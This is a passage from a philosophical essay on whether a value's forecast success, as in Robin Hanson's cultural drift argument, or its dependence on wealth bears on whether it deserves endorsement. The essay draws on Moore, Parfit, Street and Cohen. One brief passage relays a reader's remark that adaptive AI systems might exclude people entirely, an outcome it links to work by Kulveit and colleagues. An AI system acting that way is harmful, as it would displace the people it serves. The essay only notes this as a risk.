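The last fraction is how many times more likely the creed is to win if its teaching is right than if it is wrong. If it spreads through large families and strict schools, it will grow as fast whether or not it is right, so the fraction is 1. A citizen who gave the creed a 5% chance of being right should stay at 5% after hearing the forecast. If it spreads instead by convincing well-informed adults who have heard the best objections, it might be three times as likely to win if it is right, in which case her 5% should rise to about 14%.

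In science, a theory's success is often evidence that it is true, because scientists test theories in ways that false ones are more likely to fail. Surgeons who accepted that germs caused infection and adopted Joseph Lister's antiseptic methods after 1867 lost fewer patients. If the theory had been badly wrong, they would probably have done no better than other surgeons. A forecast in 1870 that germ theory would win over the medical profession was therefore some evidence that the theory was true.

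But a scientific theory's success is evidence for it only when it comes about in the right way. In 1948 the Soviet authorities suppressed ordinary genetics in favour of Trofim Lysenko's theory that organisms could pass on acquired characteristics, and his ideas remained dominant there until the 1960s. Foreseeing this in 1940 would have given a geneticist no reason to believe Lysenko's theory.

Moral beliefs have no obvious equivalent of the surgeon's death rate, but some philosophers think careful reflection provides a similar test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Michael Huemer, who explains the liberalisation of the past few centuries largely by growing insight into moral truth. It also cites Philip Kitcher, who explains moral progress through social and cultural change without appealing to such truth. If Huemer is right, a value gains some support when it spreads through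 reflection. That doesn't help the creed, but the citizen has to apply the same test to her own values. Where tolerance spread because powerful countries imposed it or rich ones made it fashionable, its success is no evidence for it either.

She might instead expect good values to make a society stronger, so that winning is indirect evidence of goodness. Moore allowed that someone could hold this view without committing a fallacy, but they would first have to work out what is good and then show that the winners usually have it. By then, he thought, they would hardly need evolution to guide them. An army can win because its soldiers trust their officers or because its officers shoot deserters, so a list of victories doesn't show whether the causes of success were good or bad. *Making Sense of the Right Side of History* (2022) also rejects these arguments, even in a version that doesn't assume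 history follows a path of its own.

The creed's growth is evidence about how to raise many children and keep them in the community. If the citizen wants a large and close family, she might learn from the believers' shared childcare or weekly meals. Their intolerance may have nothing to do with the growth, or it may be the main cause, because punishment frightens people into staying. Even if she learned that persecution helps a creed grow, that would not be a reason for her to persecute anyone.

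### Values that cannot last

Many philosophers, following Immanuel Kant, hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If selection will eventually destroy tolerance whatever anyone does, nobody has a duty to make tolerance last forever.

That conclusion is much too weak to justify the citizen in giving up tolerance. She can be tolerant today, and she can probably help to keep her country tolerant for decades, since after 50 years believers will number 4 million out of 53 million, or about 8% of the population. Doctors treat patients even though all patients eventually die. And even if she had no duty to save tolerance, that wouldn't give her a duty or a reason to join the persecutors.

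Predicting that people will not do something also doesn't show that they cannot do it. A friend may correctly predict that a smoker will still be smoking next year, even though the smoker could quit. Hanson's forecast assumes that no strong central control will prevent what it predicts, so it cannot prove that such control is impossible. If tolerance disappears only because its supporters do nothing, its disappearance doesn't excuse them. But the citizen can do little alone, so her duty may depend on how many others will help, and a good forecast of that is relevant to it.

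The critic Leslie Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893), raised this worry about Huxley's plan to combat the cosmic process. He feared that human beings, the smaller party in that fight, "may get the worst of it". In a modern version, humans evolved to care mainly about their own group, so movements for universal concern are bound to fail. Buchanan and Powell call this "evoconservatism", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have used it to argue against cosmopolitan reform. Buchanan and Powell's own evidence that people become more inclusive in safe conditions, described above, counts against the strong version. If the strong version were true, it would be a reason to expect less of people and to rely more on laws than on goodwill, but it wouldn't make hostility to outsiders admirable.

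Feasibility does matter when people choose how to pursue a value. Moore accepted that evolution might show "what it is possible to attain" and by what means, which he called a humble role. Suppose the citizen could campaign either for a national school system that teaches tolerance to every child or for a legal right to leave any religious community, with housing and money for those who do. If the creed will certainly abolish the schools once it has enough votes, but is likely to accept the right to leave because it wants converts from other sects, she has a reason to choose the right to leave. She still judges each plan by how well it protects people from persecution.

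Some plans to preserve a value would defeat their own purpose. If the only way to keep the creed small were to take believers' children from them, the citizen could not preserve a tolerant society by tolerant means. She might then let the creed grow because she values tolerance.

### Happy descendants

In his 2009 essay on Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that our poorer descendants will be "basically happy" but gives no argument for this. People adapt to much hardship, and many people in poor countries tell interviewers that they are happy, though on average they rate their lives much lower than people in rich countries do. Descendants who can redesign their minds might also make themselves content with almost anything. Their happiness would then be real, but it would be weak evidence that their society was just.

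Suppose he is right and most people in the creed's future are happy. This would be a good reason not to regard that future as a catastrophe, and the citizen should be less willing to make great sacrifices to prevent it. If she had thought it would be better for nobody to live then, she should reconsider.

It would not show that the creed's future is the best one available. Moore raised a similar objection to Spencer, who seemed to think that more life is always better if it contains more pleasure than pain. Moore replied that a small amount of very pleasant life might contain more pleasure in total than the largest possible amount of life that is only just worth living. For example, 10 billion people with 20 units of happiness each have 200 billion units in total, twice as many as 100 billion people with one unit each.

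A larger crowd would reverse the result, since a trillion people with one unit each have a total of a trillion. In 1984 Derek Parfit called this kind of implication the "repugnant conclusion", because it means that a world of excellent lives can be worse than a large enough world of lives barely worth living. Some philosophers accept the conclusion, and others reject adding up happiness in this way. "Basically happy" doesn't settle the matter, because it specifies neither the size of the population nor the quality of its lives, and people could still disagree morally if they knew both.

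Average happiness in the creed's future could be high with 98% of people content and the other 2% in prison for worshipping differently. The citizen would also want to know whether intolerance made the majority happy. They might be just as happy with the same families, songs and certainty about God, and nobody in prison for their worship. In that case, their happiness supports the families and songs but not the prisons.

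If the creed is going to win anyway, its happy descendants will exist whether or not she converts today. Joining now would mainly make the persecution come sooner. The more certain the forecast is, the less her support can add to the predicted good.

### Their approval

The believers in the citizen's country would look back on its tolerant past much as the descendants in Hanson's essay look back on us. Their children would learn that the age of tolerance was a time of confusion before people returned to the truth.

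She could have predicted this without knowing whether the creed was right. People mostly learn their standards from their society and then judge that society by them. A community whose members despise its values tends to change the values or lose the members. So later generations will probably approve of the result whether the creed or tolerance wins, and their approval cannot help her choose between them.

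This rule has exceptions. Thomas Jefferson condemned slavery while he owned hundreds of people. When people criticise a system that benefits them, they are judging by something other than loyalty, so their verdict deserves attention. Approval also counts for something when people could easily have chosen differently. In the 1860s, John Stuart Mill proposed that to learn which of two pleasures is better, we should ask people who know both. Young Amish adults come closer to Mill's judges than the creed's members do, because they decide for themselves whether to be baptised, and the great majority choose to be. But most leave school at about 14, and those who leave the church after baptism face shunning. The creed punishes anyone who leaves, so its members' approval counts for much less than that of the Amish.

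Future people's wishes can matter even if they are no evidence of what is right. If they will want a church in every village, that is a reason to leave them some churches. But it is not a reason to bring those wishes about. Parfit imagined being offered an addictive drug, harmless and free for life. He would wake every morning with a strong desire for more, which another dose would satisfy. Few people would think that the offer improved their lives. Similarly, the creed could raise a billion people who want to live under it and then give them what they want, but that is not enough to make the project good.

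### Planning for an unwelcome future

A forecast that a value will win could be a reason to endorse that value only if winning is evidence that the value is right. For that, it must win through argument or through some test that mistaken values tend to fail. Hanson forecasts that values will win through reproduction, so his forecast gives no such evidence. The happiness of future people is also a moral reason, but it supports whatever makes them happy, which may not be what made their ancestors numerous. A forecast can also affect what we should aim for by showing what is feasible, but that doesn't make the winning value worth endorsing. The fact that people will approve of the value once it has won adds almost nothing.

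The forecast does give the citizen good reasons to plan. Suppose that her country's constitution can change only with the support of two-thirds of voters, and that believers turn out at the same rate as everyone else and always vote the same way. After about 115 years they will be a third of the electorate and can block any new constitutional protection for other religions. After 140 years they can pass ordinary laws, and after about 165 they can rewrite the constitution alone. If she wants strong guarantees for people who leave the creed, her successors have a little over a century to obtain them, and that will be easier while believers are few and might want protection themselves.

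In the first volume of *The Open Society*, Popper warned that a society that tolerates the intolerant without limit may lose its tolerance. But he thought it unwise to suppress intolerant views as long as people could answer them with argument and public opinion could keep them in check. He reserved the right to use force against those who refused argument and taught their followers to answer it with violence. A forecast that a group will win by having large families wouldn't by itself meet that condition.

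All these reasons depend on what the planner already wants. The same forecast gives a believer a reason to be patient, avoid provoking the majority and wait for the votes. Someone who cares only about her own safety might have a reason to profess the creed, which is different from thinking it true or good. Henry of Navarre, the Protestant heir to the French throne, became a Catholic in 1593 because most of France would not accept a Protestant king. Five years later he used his position as king to give French Protestants legal protection through the Edict of Nantes, which lasted 87 years, until his grandson Louis XIV revoked it.

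Hanson's later argument for caring about adaptiveness also starts from something that people may already want, which is for their influence to last.

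## Hanson's later argument for caring about adaptiveness

In 2009 Hanson predicted that adaptive values would return, without asking anyone to help bring them back. By 2024 he was telling audiences that he was scared, and soon after he urged them to reconsider their values.

Hanson's 2021 Overcoming Bias post on evolved values made part of this argument. He allowed that people might pursue what they value now instead of competing for descendants, but said their tendencies would then become "a declining fraction of future behavior". He thought this applied to altruists too. Suppose 100 people each build one useful bridge per generation, and the work leaves them so little time for children that each generation of builders is a quarter smaller than the last. Another 100 people spend more time on their families, build 80 bridges per generation and keep their numbers steady. After two generations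 the first group has built 175 bridges and the second 160. After three the first group is behind, and its total will never exceed 400. But this assumes that only the builders' children build bridges. If their neighbours' children also take up the work, the first group's influence may outlast its family lines.

In 2024, almost fifteen years after the dreamtime essay, Hanson asked how he had come so close to his current view and still missed it. He had noticed that there were fewer cultures and that selection was weaker, but not that culture itself was changing faster. Because he was comparing three eras, he had not thought about how values would keep changing within the present one. He also had not considered how hard and painful it might be to strengthen selection again.

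He had reached the new view by thinking about birth rates, as he told the blogger Ivan in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. Standard growth models imply that innovation stops when population falls, so he looked for the causes of falling fertility. He found about half a dozen cultural trends that all lowered it, and wondered why so many had gone wrong together.

### Cultural drift

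Hanson's later argument rests on cultural drift. He thinks of culture as a second system of natural selection, in which people copy habits from many others besides their parents. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he divides cultural change into three kinds. In the first, people follow an evolved programme that changes their behaviour when they are, say, rich or crowded. In the second, selection favours one habit over another. He calls everything else drift, and sees no particular reason to expect it to be adaptive.

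This moves the blame away from wealth. Most of the seven reasons Hanson gave in 2009 involved evolved responses that misfire in modern conditions, which are programmes in this sense, but drift can happen without such a trigger. Wealth still matters, mainly because it lets failing cultures survive.

Hanson worries only about features that a whole group has to share. An engineer who dislikes her company's documentation rules can't follow her own, so such rules improve mainly when companies with better ones outcompete the others. Similarly, only Iran allows paying kidney donors, and nobody elsewhere can try it alone. He thinks innovation is doing very well where individuals can experiment by themselves, as with most technology.

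He pictures cultures as a cloud of points that has to stay inside a moving region where cultures thrive. Whether it does depends on how many points there are, how harshly those outside the region suffer, how fast the region moves, and how much the points wander. Hanson thinks all four have changed for the worse since 1700:

| | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cultures | Hundreds of thousands | Between one and ten |
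| Selection between them | Strong, through famine, war and disease | Weak, mainly through birth rates |
| Time for the world economy to double | About 1,000 years | Under 20 years |
| Attitude to cultural change | Resistance | Enthusiasm |

The number of cultures matters because only a few need to stay in the region to refill it. If each culture independently had a 90% chance of wandering out over some period, the chance that all of them would leave would be about 35% with ten cultures and about 1 in 40,000 with a hundred.

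Hanson says that cultural variety fell first when governments drew peasants into national cultures, as France did in the late nineteenth century, and again when elites around the world became more alike. He doesn't count differences in food, clothes and holidays as variety. Fans of *Star Trek* and *Star Wars* like different things but live much the same lives, so selection doesn't favor either group. Ivan objected that religious and conservative people still have more children than others. Hanson replied that even ten varieties would be far fewer than hundreds of thousands.

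On the speed of change, Hanson argues that from about 1900 intellectuals began to seek cultural change on purpose, and that high schools and colleges created youth movements to push for it. These movements took their cues from art, politics and each other, rather than from any evidence of whether a change would help their society last.

### Doubts about the diagnosis

Hanson's best evidence comes from companies, because there are many of them and they fail often. He writes in *Culture-Guiding Futarchy* that firms last less than 20 years in the S&P 500, mostly because their cultures go bad. Chief executives have great power and strong incentives to fix this, yet two-thirds of their attempts to change a firm's culture fail. Only a steady supply of new firms keeps the average culture healthy.

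A reader suggested regression to the mean as another explanation. Firms enter the index after an unusually good run, which is partly luck and tends not to last. They also leave it when another company buys them. So these figures show that successful firms rarely stay on top, but not how much of the decline is cultural.

Other readers thought that Hanson underrated competition between ideas. Slavery lost its legal standing almost everywhere without slave-owning peoples dying out, and millions of migrants have moved to rich countries and taken up some of their customs. Such selection works much faster than differences in birth rates, but it favours whatever people find attractive or successful at the time. The small-family norm has spread very successfully this way, which is what worries Hanson.

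Tan (2026), in *The sterile society*, agrees that modern societies are losing variety but blames overly strong selection. Tan argues that competition rewards whoever does best on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, and so removes the variety that long-term adaptation needs. Newspapers competing for clicks, for example, may come to look alike. Tan and Hanson could both be right, since pressure to sell something this month can grow while pressure to last for three centuries weakens.

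Hanson's forecast of where drift will lead is more doubtful. He expects something like the fall of Rome, in which population declines, innovation stops within 50 to 100 years and societies become less liberal, until an insular, fertile group replaces them. His precedent is the early Christians, who he says doubled every 20 years for three centuries, which would be growth by a factor of about 33,000. The sociologist Rodney Stark estimated a similar rate, but he thought many of the new Christians had converted through friends and relatives. The Amish, who are insular and fertile, win very few converts, so they are not repeating that success.

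After the interview, Ivan reviewed the forecast in *Considerations on Cultural Drift* and found the link from population to innovation the weakest part. Hanson relies on a model by the economist Charles Jones, who says his results are "not a forecast". Robert Boyd, who studies cultural evolution, argues that universities and other specialised institutions have made progress less dependent on population size. Hanson thinks Boyd doesn't know the relevant economics. Hanson also accepts that cheap human-level AI could do the work of the missing people if it arrived in time. AI systems already do a growing share of research, so the forecast that innovation will stop for lack of people now looks weak. This doesn't undermine the rest of the diagnosis, because machines could keep an economy growing while its shared values continued to drift.

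### The case for giving adaptiveness weight

Hanson's simplest argument is that a goal can shape the distant future only if someone there still holds it. He applies this to inventions, such as a better way to powder wigs, which was of little use once men stopped wearing them. So people who care about the distant future should ask whether anyone then will share their goals, and give some weight to whatever keeps such people numerous.

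This gives people who don't care about the distant future no reason to care about adaptiveness, and Hanson told Ivan that he doesn't know what he can do for them. Elsewhere he compares them to a drug addict who wants pleasure now and will probably be dead in a few months. But the addict will probably regret throwing away his life, whereas someone who doesn't mind what people value in the year 2400 need not regret anything.

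Hanson's second argument concerns where values come from. *You Are Not Your Values* compares values to clothes. People identify with both, but someone who finds a large tear in a coat can take it off and look for another. Hanson counts among values people's sense of what counts as a win, whom they respect, what they think everyone must or must not do, and what they prefer when no rule applies. People absorb nearly all of these from others and come to feel defined by them. But they existed before they took on these values, and if they became convinced that the process that handed the values down was badly broken, they could look for less damaged ones.

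People exist before they acquire their values, which shows that they can survive a change of values. But that earlier time gives them no basis for choosing new ones, just as a small child who hasn't yet learned a language can't judge which language is best. An adult who replaces one value has to judge the replacement by others. A reader said that the values they had formed at about 16 were so much a part of them that they would rather die than have someone reset them.

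Calling something "broken" also requires a standard. Suppose a shopkeeper learned the piano because music drew customers, and taught his daughter to love it. If music stops drawing customers, she has no reason to love the piano less. Similarly, the fact that selection no longer keeps values adaptive is a defect only to people who want adaptive values.

But old customs also had to pass tests that people care about. A village whose customs left its children hungry might not last, so customs that survived for centuries were probably compatible with feeding children. New norms have not passed such tests. This is a good reason to watch them for harm, though old societies could adopt disastrous norms too, as the cattle-killing and the Fore funerals show. The lack of testing also doesn't show which of today's values are harmful.

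Hanson's third argument is that adaptiveness is an objective standard for judging cultures, since it determined which of them ever existed. He admits that he finds his own moral views hard to defend, so he prefers arguments that don't depend on them. But explaining why a culture exists doesn't give its members a reason to approve of it. One reader answered Hanson that the height of a culture's buildings is objective too, and nobody thinks it decides whether the culture is good. The reader, who had four children, saw no reason why someone who didn't want descendants should care about scoring low on having them.

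### Good, evil and evolved morality

By May 2026 Hanson was arguing that much of what people call evil had driven human progress. In his account, predation, political rivalry, war and now capitalism have done more than cooperative ideals to make societies adaptive. Moral and religious systems often came to support whichever kind of competition was dominant, as farming-era religions supported war. He thinks capitalism is more likely than anything else to keep culture adaptive.

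Several readers thought Hanson had drawn the line between good and evil in the wrong place. They objected that firms compete largely over who can cooperate best with suppliers, staff and customers, and that a body whose cells each maximised their own growth would have cancer. These objections weaken the contrast between good and evil, but Hanson could accept them and still say that competition determines which values survive. He would need a further reason to welcome that outcome.

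In October he stated a preference outright, in a post called *Prefer Evolved To Folk Morality*. Hanson (2026) begins by granting that individuals often have good reasons to indulge in delusions, such as superstition, religion or belief in their own destiny, so a case for evolved morality can't rest on its being less deluded. In the 2009 essay, by contrast, the return to adaptive behaviour was also a return to seeing clearly.

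Two weeks earlier Hanson had written that morality is collective, since people define and enforce it together. That makes values hard to replace. A person who privately decides that their society's norms are maladaptive will still live among people who punish those who break them, and will be able to influence only their own children. Hanson accepts that anyone who tries to replace their values will seem disloyal for a time, and writes that he will stay loyal to his loved ones but "can't stay loyal to my culture".

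### Proposed remedies

The two direct ways to restore selection between cultures are to let society collapse into the harsh conditions of a few centuries ago and to break it into many isolated pieces. Hanson considers both terrible or infeasible. But Hanson wrote in October that unless people find another way to drive adaptation, civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely.

Ivan discussed the milder options with Hanson and found an obstacle to each. Governments could subsidise unusual communities, but the children would join the mainstream unless the communities were insular, and voters hate insular communities that seem like cults. Regions could experiment with different norms, but national law now sets most of the important ones. National governments could try to make their own cultures more adaptive, but that would remind people of Social Darwinism, the use of evolutionary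 ideas to justify racism and inequality.

Hanson's favourite remedy is futarchy, his system of government in which voters choose goals and betting markets guide the choice of policies to meet them. A large state would give perhaps 30% of the weight among its goals to a distant one that people could hold sacred and that a collapse would delay, such as the date when a million people live in space or when people achieve immortality. The rest would go to ordinary goods such as peace, income, respect and leisure. He thinks people give up on a mundane goal when it demands large sacrifices, but may be proud to suffer for a sacred one.

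Since even experts don't know how to steer a culture, Hanson wants to practise on companies first. Employees, customers and investors would bet on how a firm's policies, its culture and its share price affect one another. Each person could bet on the part they knew best, and the market would combine their bets into a single forecast.

Hanson has also proposed something similar for small groups. Markets would estimate each group's future adaptive success, and the group's leaders would gain if the estimate rose and lose their jobs if it fell. He concedes that it would be hard to persuade most people to care about their group's adaptive success. For large groups, he thinks a concrete goal like settling space might work nearly as well.

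A share price responds to a company's mistakes within months or years, but nobody would learn for centuries whether a policy had prevented the collapse of a civilisation, so success with companies might not carry over. Tan's argument raises a further problem, because a date for living in space is a proxy. A government could meet it by putting a million volunteers in orbit while the culture at home got worse. The other 70% of the weight would limit this but not rule it out. The goal would also not protect any particular value, since a theocracy could settle space as well as a democracy could.

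Another proposal is to let capitalism run much more of life. Critics say that capitalists neglect the distant future, which Hanson blames on laws that stop foundations from reinvesting their income forever. Without those laws, he argues, foundations would grow until they drove interest rates down to the economy's growth rate, and investors would then care about the far future. Britain restricted such funds in 1800, after the merchant Peter Thellusson left most of his fortune to accumulate for generations. But Benjamin Franklin's two bequests legally ran for 200 years and still fell far short of his hopes, which suggests that the law is not the only obstacle.

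Hanson notes that capitalism runs most of AI development, so he expects AI firms to keep developing adaptive cultures, and drift might end if AIs replaced people throughout the economy. A reader pointed out that the most obvious adaptation for such AIs would be to exclude people entirely. That is close to the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear, and it would end drift but preserve little of what people now hope to keep.

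### From whose standpoint is drift bad?

Hanson gave a talk on cultural drift in 2024 at Manifest, a forecasting conference. In *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong asked from whose standpoint drift was a problem. Hanson had told the audience to look at culture from the outside, but from there a liberal culture that dies out and gives way to the Amish is selection working "as intended". The losses he listed, such as liberality, innovation and the "precious things" of the present, are losses only to people who value them. The contributor valued them too, and wondered why Hanson didn't simply say that illiberal cultures were growing faster and that this was bad.

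Hanson replied in the comments that people do value things in their culture that would disappear if a very different culture replaced it. He wrote that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to prevent its fall and replacement by a Christian one. He had asked people to look at their culture from outside so that they would see the threat. The contributor answered that this was still an inside view, because only the culture's members mind losing it.

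The contributor was right about this, and Hanson's reply largely concedes it. The outside view can show members that their culture is in danger, but their reason to act on that comes from what they already value, just as an X-ray can reveal a tumour but a patient seeks treatment because they want to live. A reader of *You Are Not Your Values* made the general point that people can criticise a value only by bringing it into conflict with another value they hold. If their values are defective in a way they don't care about, learning of the defect won't move them.

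A commenter on LessWrong suggested a better version of the argument. With little variety and weak selection, a culture may accumulate faults as a species accumulates harmful mutations, and become worse at achieving whatever its members want. Parents who want happy children and voters who want honest courts would then have reason to worry, even if they don't care about descendants in the year 2400. Hanson and others have mentioned loneliness, addiction and mental illness as possible signs. Drift would matter to nearly everyone if it caused these problems, but they have many other possible causes, and the evidence that drift causes them is much weaker than the evidence on birth rates.

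### A means or an end?

Hanson usually writes as though adaptiveness were a means to preserving other things people value. He told Ivan that a culture can't preserve everything, so people should choose the few things they care about most and combine them with something adaptive. He would choose open intellectual inquiry, which he thinks the Amish and the Haredim would not preserve. He compares the present to a ship heading for an iceberg. Passengers can fight for the wheel or get into the lifeboats, and either way they must decide what to save.

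How much sacrifice this justifies depends on the odds. Suppose a culture with all its present values has a 10% chance of still shaping the world in 300 years, and a revised version has a 50% chance. For someone who cares only about that distant influence, the revision is the better bet if it keeps more than a fifth of what they value. The threshold is the first chance divided by the second. Someone who also cares about people living now would want the revision to keep more, because it might restrict people's lives for generations. If the revision gave up what someone cared about most, better odds for the rest might not make up for it.

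At other times Hanson seems to want adaptiveness for its own sake. When a reader asked how capitalism could last if something fitter replaced it, the reply, apparently from Hanson, was that perhaps people should want a stronger form of evolution to win if one arose. He has also said that people are not very good at telling powerful general means from ultimate ends. If the two never conflict, it makes little difference whether adaptiveness is a means or an end.

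Valuing adaptiveness as an end conflicts with valuing it as a means in extreme cases. Shulman's Locusts, which want only to spread, would be more adaptive than any human society if they won, and nothing that Hanson or anyone else now values would survive among them. Someone who valued adaptiveness as an end would have to count that as a success, while someone who valued it as a way to keep inquiry, music or kindness alive would count it as a total loss. None of Hanson's three arguments gives the second person a reason to change their mind. The first starts from goals that people already have, the second needs some other value to show that their values are broken, and the third offers a measure without a reason to care about it.

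So the argument supports adaptiveness as an instrumental value, and only for people who want something to last. Hanson's favourite remedy fits this reading, since citizens would pursue settlements in space or immortality and become adaptive as a result. Amish families similarly aim to obey God, and their adaptiveness follows from that.

One of Hanson's readers doubted that a fixed value, such as open inquiry, could survive inside a culture that was otherwise free to adapt. If open inquiry sometimes hurt the group, its members would be under pressure to define it more narrowly or put off checking whether they still practised it. The reader feared that the only stable choices were complete adaptation and complete stasis. Hanson agrees that local stasis fails against competitors, and he has called permanent stasis infeasible or not worthwhile.

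People would also disagree about what to put in the package. One reader, who most valued kindness and community, said they would prefer a world full of Amish to a version of present culture that had given up those values.

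## Does a value's dependence on wealth count against it?

Ana, who lives in a rich country, believes that adults should choose whom they marry. In her family's farming village, parents usually decided, because a marriage settled who would work the land and who would look after the old. Once young people earned wages and old people drew pensions, much less depended on the match, and most people came to think it was the couple's business. Suppose Ana learns that nobody in her country would believe in free choice of spouse if the country had stayed poor. She may reasonably ask whether a belief that depends on her country's wealth deserves her confidence.

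The supposition goes beyond the evidence. Many English villagers chose their own spouses in 1600, when they were poor by any modern standard, and the patterns in the surveys and birth rates discussed earlier could well have causes other than wealth. But the supposition is worth granting, because if Ana can keep her belief under it, she can also keep her belief under a weaker one.

### Undermining a belief without refuting it

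A debunking argument tries to show that a belief or value loses support because its cause has nothing to do with its being correct. Nathan Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, gives the usual form, which comes from the philosopher Guy Kahane:

1. Some process explains why a person holds a belief.
2. That process does not track the truth.
3. The person's belief is therefore unjustified.

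Richard Joyce illustrated the idea in 2006 with an imaginary pill. In the version in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad 2024), a man believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that someone gave him a pill to make him believe it. Until he looks it up, he has no good reason to hold the belief, but he shouldn't conclude that it's false. One species of baobab does in fact grow wild in north-western Australia.

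If wealth worked on Ana like the pill, she would lose her grounds for thinking that couples should choose, but this would not give her grounds for thinking that parents should. A debunking argument alone therefore can't justify her returning to the village's view.

The best-known debunking argument is about evolution. Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, directs it against the view that some moral truths hold whatever anyone values, even after reflection. Almost everywhere, people think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers and that they should repay help. Natural selection explains this easily, since creatures inclined to attack their offspring left few descendants. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel that they should kill other men's infants, and the mothers might not hold it against them.

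Someone who believes in independent truths about value could say that selection had no connection with them. On that view, Street says, our values are like a boat that sets out for Bermuda but goes wherever the wind and tides push it, so it could arrive only by luck. To the objection that careful thought could steer the boat, Street replies that people can test a value only against their other values, which selection has also shaped.

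The believer could say instead that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths, just as it favoured those who could see cliffs. Street thinks there is a simpler explanation. Judging that one should repay help was useful because it led people to do so, whether or not the judgment was true. But nobody can explain why seeing a cliff kept people alive without supposing that there was a cliff.

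Street adds that the same problem arises with any cause that has shaped enough of our values, if the best explanation of how it did so doesn't involve independent moral truths. Wealth could be such a cause. If wages and pensions led people to let couples decide for themselves whether to marry, that explains the change without appeal to any truth about who ought to decide.

### The symmetry problem

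On Hanson's account, Ana's farming ancestors held adaptive values because groups with other values shrank or starved. Suppose villages where parents arranged marriages kept their fields in one piece and so raised more children. That would explain why nearly every village came to think that parents should choose, and the explanation would hold even if parents had no such right. Anyone who dismisses Ana's belief because its cause had nothing to do with whether it is correct must dismiss the village's belief too.

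The comparison probably favours Ana. Wealth changed minds partly by paying for schools, newspapers and the leisure to argue, and arguments sometimes persuade people because they are sound. Differences in birth and death rates favour correct values only if those values also help people raise more children. Some do, and a custom that has lasted for centuries is unlikely to be ruinous. But its survival is evidence about how it affects a village, not about who has the right to choose, which is Ana's question.

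Hanson's claim that modern values come from a broken process doesn't help the village's case, because even when that process worked, it spread whatever values helped people multiply, whether or not they were right. His advice to people who want their influence to last is unaffected, because it doesn't assume the old values were right.

Debunking arguments undermine every value if applied without limit. Dale and Saad, writing about which values developers should give AI systems, imagine an engineer who becomes convinced that evolution has left all human values deeply mistaken. She no longer has reason to build either her own values or her grandparents' into the system. She can't even tell it to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, because her preference for that rule would be equally suspect.

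The economist Bryan Caplan thinks this shows that something is wrong with the general argument. Most people feel that it is wrong to push a fat man in front of a trolley to save five children, and some utilitarians, who judge actions by the happiness they produce, attribute this feeling to evolution. In Econlib's *Evolution and Moral Intuition*, Caplan replies that evolution gave at least as much support to the beliefs that life is better than death and happiness better than suffering, which utilitarians don't give up. He recommends calmly reviewing beliefs that evolution may have biased and keeping those that still seem right.

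Street would say that a calm review of our values relies on the same suspect values. That is true, but nobody has any others, and Street doesn't conclude that people should stop valuing their lives. Caplan's examples show that a debunker needs more than a cause unconnected with truth, so before Ana gives up her view of marriage, she can ask for some reason to think that wealth misleads people about marriage in particular.

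Another reply to the general argument is that evolution may have given people the ability to reason without dictating their conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares moral thinking with physics, where nobody thinks natural selection supplied the content of the theories. It suggests that people may believe in equal human dignity because they have understood that humans have it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists can test their theories by experiment and moral philosophers have no test as good.

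### Oxford and Harvard

The philosopher G. A. Cohen worried about a much smaller influence on his beliefs, his choice of Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. Many philosophers distinguish analytic truths, which hold because of what the words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), from synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is ("most bachelors rent their homes"). Cohen later noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept this distinction and those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. So in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound.

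Cohen found this disturbing. He also observed that nearly everyone's political and religious beliefs have this sort of history, and that we don't normally think people irrational for holding them. Katia Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, calls an influence irrelevant if it helped to produce a belief but doesn't bear on whether the belief is true. She tries to explain why only some irrelevant influences should worry people.

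Roger White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, argues that disagreement is the only reason to worry in such cases. Cohen should worry because able people who knew what he knew came to the opposite conclusion. White imagines a version of the story in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any students it had would reject the distinction. White grants that Cohen should still worry, but thinks the worry is again about disagreement.

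If White is right, Ana has to decide how much weight to give her ancestors' disagreement. There were many of them, and they were no less intelligent than she is. But Cohen and his rivals had read the same papers, whereas Ana's ancestors never heard her arguments, and she has never had to depend on the food a son-in-law could grow.

Vavova thinks White has confused two things that often occur together. If a dictator brainwashed everybody, nobody would disagree, but people would still have reason to doubt their beliefs. She illustrates her own view with an experiment. Participants watch a short video, then read data on whether pets help chronically ill old people, and find the data convincing. The experimenters then tell them that half of the videos contained hidden cues that made viewers read the data that way, and refuse to say who saw which.

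A participant can't argue that because pet therapy works and she believes it works, she must have seen the harmless video. There is a 50% chance that she misread the data, so she should become less confident. One of the experimenters might also be under some hidden influence, but if she has no particular reason to think so, she needn't change her mind.

Vavova argues that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason does not rely on the belief in question or on the arguments for it. She rejects the stricter rule that people should revise a belief unless they have independent reason to think they are reliable. Nobody could satisfy that rule for all their beliefs at once, because setting them all aside would leave nothing to judge by.

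Cohen had considered Oxford and Harvard equally good places to learn philosophy, so he had reason to doubt himself. If he had known that Harvard's professors were spellbinding and Oxford's were dull, he could have suspected that Harvard's students were the ones under undue influence.

Ana needs to work out whether people judge questions about marriage better in a rich country or in a poor village, without assuming that couples should choose for themselves. A villager who saw a family lose its land after a bad match knows something about marriage that Ana doesn't. But Ana has met women who left violent husbands and lived well, which the villager may never have seen, because few women in the village could afford to leave.

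Evidence this mixed may not justify any particular change in Ana's confidence. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant influence gives someone a reason to investigate a belief but not to drop it. She could find out what people say about their marriages in countries where families still arrange them, especially people who have lived under both customs.

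### When wealth distorts and when it enables

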